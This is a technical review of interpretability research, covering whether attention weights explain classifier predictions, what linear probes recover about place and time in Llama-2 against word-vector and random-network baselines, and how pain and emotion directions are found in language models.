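Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. In the first, they trained the same kind of LSTM with equal weights for all words and compared it with the ordinary version. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
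|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Diabetes or not, from discharge summaries | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | Chronic or acute anaemia, from discharge summaries | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | Positive or negative sentence | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned weights added 0.069 on Diabetes but only 0.004 on AG News. Wiegreffe and Pinter commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests.

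The scores do not fully support that comment. The uniform model is a separately trained surrogate. Its score of 0.960 shows that AG News does not require learned attention weights, but a network that learned them could still depend on them. Testing this requires changing the weights in that network, as Jain and Wallace did.

### Random seeds and trained adversaries

Two identical networks can learn different weights if their training starts from different random numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight such networks for each task to measure this variation. The attention weights stayed much the same on SST but already varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable.

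They also trained complete adversarial models. Each was an LSTM that learned to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights different, by minimising

d(y′, y) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

KL is another measure of how much the two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Unlike the earlier search, this training produces one network with its own attention component, which can classify new texts unaided. The table gives the results for λ = 0.001.

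| Dataset | Original's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Average change in prediction | Difference in weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

The IMDb adversary meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's requirement because it is a complete model that scores as well as the original, with attention almost as different as it could be. It shows by example that such a model is possible. On Diabetes, the adversary scored below even the model with uniform weights. Smaller values of λ gave adversaries that matched the original's F1 on all four datasets, with weights that differed from the original's by 0.4 to 0.52.

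Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets. They also showed that the earlier search made this look considerably easier than it is, because it produced large differences in the weights with much smaller changes in the predictions than the trained adversary needed. For a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each.

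### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler network

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processed each word separately and combined the results using weights from elsewhere. If a set of weights picks out informative words, it should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
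| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights performed better than the adversary's on three of the four datasets and equally well on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few words are enough to determine the answer in that task, which makes helpful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original's on Anemia than on the other datasets.

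The original's weights are clearly not arbitrary. They helped a different kind of network more than the weights it learned for itself, and on IMDb they brought it up to the level of the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the adversary's poor results as evidence that its weights are not an equally good explanation, which is less convincing. An adversarial LSTM can put its weight on "was" and still classify a review correctly if the vector there carries information about "waste" from elsewhere in the review. The small network has only the word "was", so the same weight is useless to it. Training also pushed the adversary's weights away from the words that the original weighted heavily, so they were likely to be a bad guide to informative words.

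### Plausible and faithful explanations

The two papers disagreed partly about what an explanation is. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model used. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the debate, stresses that an explanation can be one without the other. For example, a heatmap that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

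Jain and Wallace gave good evidence that heatmaps from these LSTMs are often not faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply did not overturn their shuffling results or the weak correlations they found. But Jain and Wallace did not show that attention is uninformative in every classifier. Attention behaved much as people expect on the Diabetes dataset and in the simpler networks whose vectors did not mix words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights tend to mark useful words, and that finding separate weights for each text is weak evidence about which alternative models exist. They did not show that the weights reveal why an LSTM made a particular prediction, and they advised caution to anyone seeking one true explanation from the weights.

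### Attention weights in Transformers

Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most work on language. They apply attention in every layer, usually through many heads, each with its own attention weights. A single heatmap therefore has to leave out most of the weights or combine them.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) ran a modern counterpart of the uniform-weights test. They replaced attention with fixed random numbers that don't depend on the input, and trained the rest of the network as usual.

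| Task | Standard Transformer | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 92.56% |
| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 11.24% |

The sentiment task still doesn't require learned attention, but looking up a value in a list depends on it heavily. The random version was also clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers debating attention using only sentiment tasks would have missed this difference.

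Attention weights in current language models contain information about which words matter, but simply averaging the weights over all heads can miss it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used attention weights to predict how much deleting part of a text would change a model's answer. The average worked poorly for some models. For a question about the length of an American football player's shortest field goal, for instance, it was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. The researchers then gave each head its own coefficient, fitted to the measured effects of deletions in 2,000 training examples. With these coefficients, the weights predicted the effects of deletions in new texts about as well as methods that run many deletions on every text.

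In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) got useful scores without fitting anything. Information can travel from a word to the answer along many routes through a Transformer's layers, and they scored each word by its strongest single route. In tests on four models with up to 4 billion parameters, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the average effect of two random replacements of the word. The effects are noisy, since those of the two replacements correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. Even so, Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that a better score could reach a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the average. Two older methods that combine all the routes mostly reflected where a word stood in the text. One of them, attention flow, ranked the tested words exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts for one family of models. Many of the words tested were likely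 to matter, and the prompts were short with one-token answers, so the scores may be less accurate for longer answers.

A word can also matter a lot while getting hardly any attention from the head that a researcher happens to plot. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer to sort elliptic curves, a family of equations, into two classes, using a sequence of 128 numbers for each curve as input. Konda swapped activations between curves of different classes, one position at a time, to measure how much each position affected the output.

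| Position in the sequence | Effect on the output | Attention from one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 (largest) | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Attention weights matched the broad pattern: prime-numbered positions got more attention and generally had larger effects. But the weights were poor predictors of which primes mattered most. The table covers only one head, however, so another head may have passed on the information from position 31.

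Changing the attention weights directly has given mixed results. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four language models gave to punctuation and to words such as "of" and "the". Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% at five positions back, the only distance they checked, but no model improved overall. They conclude that such words contribute through the information in their activations and not through the attention they receive. The lack of improvement is weak evidence for this, because a model may already give these words about the right amount of attention. Dangal and Shakya also tested the larger models with few random seeds.

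Removing attention can greatly reduce accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that blocking attention from the answer options to the passage in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing one particular attention link in small Transformers trained on brackets made accuracy collapse, while removing a random link lowered it by only 0.014.

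In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed attention weights by altering the input to the component that computes them. This avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection because the component itself stays in place. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, which answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They had found some attention heads that were active when a statement was true and others that were active when it was false. They weakened a feature for "yellow" and strengthened one for "red" in the input to these heads. The first group's attention to "banana" fell, the second group's rose, and the answer changed to "No". The weights were therefore part of the mechanism behind this answer.

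Kamath and colleagues still don't consider attention weights alone a useful explanation. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model adds "Sally". The weights show that it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another. The researchers traced this attention to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the input to the relevant heads, the model predicted other common names for aunts.

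They had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending. Changing a few heads may therefore leave a Transformer's output the same even if the output normally depends on them.

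## Place and time read from language models: word vectors and random networks as baselines

Researchers often study a language model's activations with probes, small trained models like those Akyürek and colleagues used to look for n-gram frequencies. If a probe can predict where a city lies from the activations for its name, the language model may contain something like a map. Researchers can test that conclusion by also training probes on static word vectors and on networks with random weights, neither of which has learned to process a name in context. If those probes do as well, the original probe's success is not evidence that the language model built a map.

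### Linear probes and R²

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a₁ to a_d are the activations for a name, the predicted latitude is

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Researchers train the probe on names with known locations, without changing the language model. They usually fit the probe's weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits memorisation, which is a risk because the language model produces thousands of activations for each name. Researchers then test the probe on names left out of its training.

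The usual score is R², which compares the probe's errors with those from always predicting the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

If four cities lie at latitudes 10, 30, 50 and 70, their average latitude is 40, and predicting 40 every time gives squared errors that add up to 2,000. A probe that predicts 20, 30, 50 and 60 has squared errors of 100, 0, 0 and 100, so its R² is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and predictions with a larger total squared error than that give a negative R².

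A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. Its typical error is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the true values, so the error is 35% of the spread when R² is 0.88 and 71% when R² is 0.5. Places around the world are so spread out that a probe can be off by hundreds of kilometres and still have an R² of 0.9.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023. Their datasets included 39,585 places around the world, such as cities, lakes and buildings, and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token in each layer. The table gives R² on names the probes weren't trained on, using activations from 60% of the way through the layers. The model names include the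 number of parameters in billions.

| Predicted fact | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Local detail was much harder to recover, with R² between 0.22 and 0.36 for schools, churches and other sites within New York City.

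Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world, and took their results as evidence for the latter. They concluded that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model" but did not claim to have found a full one, which would also have to represent how the world changes.

They also raised a serious objection themselves. The activations might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then assign every place its country's average latitude and longitude, which would put Paris and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the real coordinates it was trained on, not from the network.

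To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.170 when it had not. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, since a hierarchy of features for other regions could also produce it. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.129 to 0.133.

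### Why word vectors contain coordinates

A static word vector, typically 300 numbers long, doesn't change with context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Researchers represent a name with several words by averaging the words' vectors, which discards their order. A probe on these averages measures how well fixed word associations predict a place's location without any computation over context.

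The surrogate here replaces the language model's activations. Word vectors cannot write text or answer questions, so the two models with equal performance are probes, one trained on word vectors and the other on the activations.

Word vectors can contain coordinates because people mention nearby places together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the consequences mathematically. They assumed that the probability of finding places i and j near each other in a text is

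P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

where P(i) and P(j) are how often each place occurs, d is the distance between them, and C depends on distance alone. When C falls smoothly with distance, the word vectors vary in waves across the map. The longest waves account for most of the variation, so one component might rise steadily from west to east and another might rise and fall once.

A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, which is what a linear probe needs to recover longitude. In the theory, the limit on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of wave components. Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

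For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns predicted from distance alone resembled those in word vectors and in a large language model. Karkada and colleagues also tested how robust such patterns are by removing every co-occurrence of one month with another from their Wikipedia statistics. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" still linked December to the other winter months. The researchers expect geography to work similarly, since many words are associated with particular places.

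If place names appear together less often in text the farther apart the places are, the "superficial statistics" already contain a rough map. Word vectors therefore can't show whether a language model has a map in this weak sense, but they can show how much of the map was available before the model did any processing.

An early comparison, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), found little sign that language models' processing made the locations of cities easier to recover than from static word vectors. It probed five language models and Word2Vec's static vectors for the coordinates of 3,527 cities, and scored each probe by how much smaller its error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the best language model and 36% for GPT-2. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec had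 a larger reduction than all five language models. But the average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, and as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out, the largest model had only 345 million parameters.

### The same places and people without the network

Elan Barenholtz repeated the comparison with Gurnee and Tegmark's own data in *World Properties without World Models*. Barenholtz kept their places and historical figures, their split into training and test names, and the same kind of probe, but replaced the activations with averaged word vectors. Three published sets of vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 and 0.78 in Barenholtz's reproduction. Word associations alone therefore gave more than half of Llama's score on each task, but fell far short of matching it.

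Some of the associations are easy to interpret. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places were closer to the names of American universities. Southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can use each of these associations as evidence of a place's region, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

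Averaging can't distinguish places or people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec. Each belongs to a single Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. Wikipedia2Vec learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the article's links with other articles. The vector stays fixed, like a word vector, but captures the associations of a particular place or person.

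Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people. The table compares the representations on those items. Where a cell has two figures, they are for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | R², coordinates | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
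| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, another language model, on coordinates. On year of death, they do better than Pythia and about as well as Llama-2-7B, with a difference of about 0.01 that is well within the uncertainty. Much of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors may therefore come from identifying which place or person a name refers to.

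Pythia and the entity vectors have similar R², but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, less than half the entity vectors' 2,448 km. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many good ones. Pythia's predictions must usually be much closer, but its large errors must be either more frequent or larger. Llama-2-7B does better than the entity vectors on both measures.

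### Sorting by country and century

Barenholtz also tested what a high R² for coordinates requires, using an oracle, a predictor that is given part of the answer. The oracle was given each place's true country and predicted the average position of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's, although it predicted the same coordinates for every place in a country. A similar oracle for centuries had an R² of 1.00, to two decimals, on year of death.

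Gurnee and Tegmark were right to worry about country features, because these scores show that a list of countries and their positions is enough for a very high R². The scores don't show that Llama-2 contains only such a list, so Barenholtz measured how well each probe ordered places within countries. This measure subtracts each country's average from the true and predicted positions and correlates what remains, so a predictor that uses only the country scores zero. Among the places with entity vectors, the correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2-7B, 0.25 and 0.11 for entity vectors, and 0.07 and 0.05 for GloVe. No representation ordered deaths well within centuries, where no correlation exceeded 0.14.

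Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting names into the right country or century. Richer word associations could plausibly improve this sorting, because places in a country share a language and institutions, and people from the same century share events and vocabulary. Llama-2 also orders places within countries better, but this adds little to R² because only 3 to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries.

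### Removing what the representations share

To find out how much information word vectors and language models share, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from each name's word vector to the language model's activations and subtracted the predicted part. A new probe then measured how much information about place or time was left.

For Llama-2-7B, this removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. R² barely changed when Barenholtz removed the same amount of variation in random directions, or repeated the original procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong names. Most of the information the probe used is therefore also in the word vectors.

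That shared information could be little more than the country or century. Barenholtz tested this by removing from the activations everything that a country label could linearly predict. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with a new probe trained after each removal. "Order within countries" is the correlation described above, and each pair of figures is for latitude and longitude.

| Removed from the activations | R² | Order within countries |
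|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country, then word-vector information | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country, then random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

Removing the country reduced R² almost to zero but improved the order within countries. If only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, a correlation of 0.55 within them accounts for only about 0.55² × 0.04, or 0.01, of the total variance. A probe trained on the full activations mostly has to separate countries, because the differences between them dominate its squared error. Once those differences are removed, training can fit the weights to the smaller differences within countries.

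Barenholtz infers that the information word vectors and language models share is mostly which country a place is in, plus some of the order of places within countries. But the table shows that the full probe understates how much local geography Llama-2 contains, and that most of this geography remains after the word-vector information is removed. These results are better evidence of finer spatial structure than the original R² of 0.88. Repeating the removal with entity vectors would be useful, because they order places within countries better than averaged word vectors do.

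### Leaving out continents and periods

Ordinary test names come from countries and centuries that also appear in the training data. Barenholtz made the task harder by leaving out a whole continent at a time. Every representation then did worse than predicting the average coordinates. Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, the median error in longitude was over 140 degrees for both language models and both sets of word vectors tested.

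This is evidence against the claim that a linear probe reads off a ready-made map in ordinary coordinates, but weaker evidence against a map of any kind. A probe trained without the Americas is tested on longitudes absent from its training data, and Karkada and colleagues describe the representation of geography as a curved sheet. A linear rule that fits one part of a curved sheet can fail badly on another, even if every place on the sheet is in order. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) presents a later method that takes such curvature into account. It searches Llama-2-7B for smooth functions of date or position that a linear probe can predict, as well as for date or position itself.

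The near-tie between Llama-2 and entity vectors on ordinary test names doesn't hold for periods of history left out of the fit. Barenholtz divided the figures into five groups of about equal size by year of death and left out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for entity vectors. The language models' predictions were poor but better than always guessing the average, while the other three did worse than that.

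### Control tasks and untrained networks

Word vectors are a baseline for what the input contains. Researchers have also asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an LSTM language model. For comparison, they gave each word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label every time the word occurred, so "dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

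Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved its accuracy largely by memorising words.

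They also probed an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained vectors for individual words. The results below are for linear probes.

| Activations | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe predicted parts of speech nearly as well from the untrained network as from ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that training still taught that layer something about parts of speech, because random labels were much harder to learn from it than from the untrained network. The second layer's probe had less access to each word's identity, so it must have relied more on other information.

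Later researchers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task for every word in the training data without learned weights. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

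Memorisation is also less of a worry for places. Hewitt and Liang's test sentences contained many words from the training sentences, but Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names, whose locations the probes can't have memorised. The probes could still use features that new names share with familiar ones, such as the typical vocabulary of a country. A random network is more useful than random labels for measuring that effect.

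### Random networks and the place probe

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the large number of statistical tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper recommends testing methods for interpreting neural networks the same way, by applying them to networks that can't contain the mechanism in question.

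One of its experiments repeated the place probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers made 100 copies of the model with random weights in the Transformer layers but the original trained token embeddings. These embeddings are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any processing, so they are its static word vectors. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each name, trained the same kind of probe on every copy, and compared the results with the trained network's.

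The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. After the random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained network did slightly better than the random ones, and by its final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. If guessing were the only baseline, almost the whole score would seem to be due to the language model. The effect is far smaller when measured against random networks, though still much too large to be chance.

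When baseline scores are very consistent, even a small difference can span many standard deviations, so a large number of them doesn't establish practical importance. The random layers also made the coordinates harder to read, so a trained network could beat them partly by preserving what the embeddings contained, without adding anything. The embeddings are therefore the better baseline for testing whether later layers add information.

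Larger language models clearly improve on word vectors at predicting location. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's own token embeddings over each name and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as GloVe. After 24 of the model's 32 layers, both figures were 0.88. Pythia-160M has about a fortieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, so its small improvement is weak evidence of what larger networks compute.

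The same paper ran two tests on BERT, an older language model, this time comparing it with copies whose weights were all random. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech gave distinguishable scores only at the middle layers. The paper argues more broadly that many incompatible explanations can fit the same network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label, also often scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

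Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this kind of baseline into their definition of a "learned" world model, which requires that no comparably simple function of the input gives the same result. They considered Gurnee and Tegmark's findings insufficient because word co-occurrences already contain some geography. The rise from 0.53 and 0.60 to 0.88 partly meets this requirement, but training also produced the token embeddings, so it's debatable whether they count as input or as part of what the network learned.

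### What the language models add

The baselines undermine the inference that a high R² means the network built a map, but they don't show that language models lack one. Llama-2-7B had a higher R² than averaged word vectors on both tasks. It also located places more precisely than entity vectors did, ordered them better within countries, and performed better when periods of history were missing.

The comparison with entity vectors is also uneven because Barenholtz gave the probe the identity of each place and person, while a language model receives only a name and has to work out what it refers to. The entity vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof that, once someone has identified the right article, its fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance. Working out the referent from a name may require the processing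 in context that the surrogate lacks.

Barenholtz explicitly declines to conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Their advantage could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and these comparisons can't fully distinguish the two explanations. Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the study, and the strongest claims in this area concern much larger ones. Averaging word vectors also understates what word associations could achieve, because it ignores word order. Barenholtz applied the same baseline to probes for pain and emotion, with similar reservations.

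Since probes cannot show whether a network uses the information they detect, Gurnee and Tegmark also changed individual neurons in Llama-2-7B. The activation of one neuron correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. By fixing this neuron at different values, they could change the decade the model predicted in every example where the prompt named a work and ended with "was written in 19". When they switched off another neuron, some of the largest increases in prediction error came where the next word was "Europe". These interventions show that the neurons affect predictions about time and place, but a neuron that encoded only a label for a decade or region could have the same effect as one that encoded a position on a timeline or map.

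Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on location more directly in two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates, then adjusted the activations for the city's name so that the probe's prediction moved closer to the true location or farther from it. Moving it closer made the models better at predicting the city's country as the next word, and moving it away made them worse. So later layers use something that the probe reads. But strengthening or weakening a country feature would also have changed how well the models predicted the country. An edit that moved a city within its country and changed the model's answer about the city's nearest neighbour would be better evidence of a map.

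## Pain and emotion directions: what a word-vector baseline cannot test

Researchers have also looked for pain and emotions in language models' activations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz compared static word vectors with two such studies, as he did for places and dates, and the vectors reproduced much of what the researchers had decoded. But both studies also altered the models' activations and recorded what the models then did. Word vectors can't be compared on those results because they don't produce behaviour.

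### Finding a direction

A language model turns a sentence into thousands of activations, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point. To find a direction for pain, they average the activations over sentences about pain and over control sentences, and subtract:

v = (average for pain) − (average for controls)

Suppose each sentence had only two activations. If the pain sentences average (5, 2) and the controls average (1, 2), then v is the difference, (4, 0). Researchers scale v to a length of 1, which gives (1, 0). They then score new sentences as a linear probe would, using the numbers in the scaled v as weights, so a sentence with activations (3, 7) scores 1 × 3 + 0 × 7 = 3.

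The difference can also pick up accidental features, such as topic or style. Both studies therefore removed from v the directions in which pain-free or neutral text varies most, taking enough of them to account for half of that text's variance.

The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three pain sentences score 9, 6 and 2, and three controls score 5, 1 and −3, the pain sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

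### Pain in 25 models and emotions in Claude

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 models with public weights and 2 to 72 billion parameters. Half of the 200 sentences in their main set described pain in a broad sense, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half, the controls, described fear, other negative emotions, things going badly, painless bodily sensations or neutral events. Every sentence ended with "I feel:", and they read the activations at the colon. On sentences not used to compute it, the direction separated pain from controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 and a median of 0.98. Sentences describing painless injuries scored below the pain sentences in every model, but above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury.

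Tagliabue and colleagues ask whether this direction functions as pain would, and say they have not shown that it is consciously experienced. They also say the direction may make a model play a character in pain, or may be a concept of pain rather than a pain-like state.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method in detail. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The direction for an emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. Of the two main dimensions of variation among the directions, one correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the other at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or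 intensity.

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", internal states that work like emotions, without claiming that it feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this is too strong. They say that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation, while Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured Claude's output. They think the study found learned concepts of emotions rather than functional emotions.

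### Word vectors on the pain sentences

Barenholtz computed the pain direction from the same sentences in the same way, but replaced the model's activations with the average of each sentence's word vectors. The table gives AUCs for pain sentences against the main controls and against two further sets.

| Representation | Main controls | Everyday statements | Intense positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
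| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | separated in every model | separated in every model |

Word vectors reached an AUC of 0.88, much closer to the language models than a baseline that counted keywords, which reached 0.73. But 0.88 still means that about 12% of pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 2% for the median language model.

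Word vectors were worst at separating pain from intense positive experiences. None of the main controls described strong joy, so nothing in the method made the direction exclude it, and an average of word vectors may mostly reflect whether a sentence describes an overwhelming feeling. The language models' directions were built from the same controls but still separated pain from joy. This difference is better evidence than the AUCs on the main controls that the language models add something beyond word vectors.

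Word vectors also cast doubt on an argument that the pain direction is specific to pain. Its cosine similarity to the fear direction was only 0.12 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). But the method subtracts an average that includes fear sentences, which makes the two directions less similar. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences alone, the similarity rose to 0.58, and the pain direction's similarity to negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in word vectors.

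### Stories that never name the emotion

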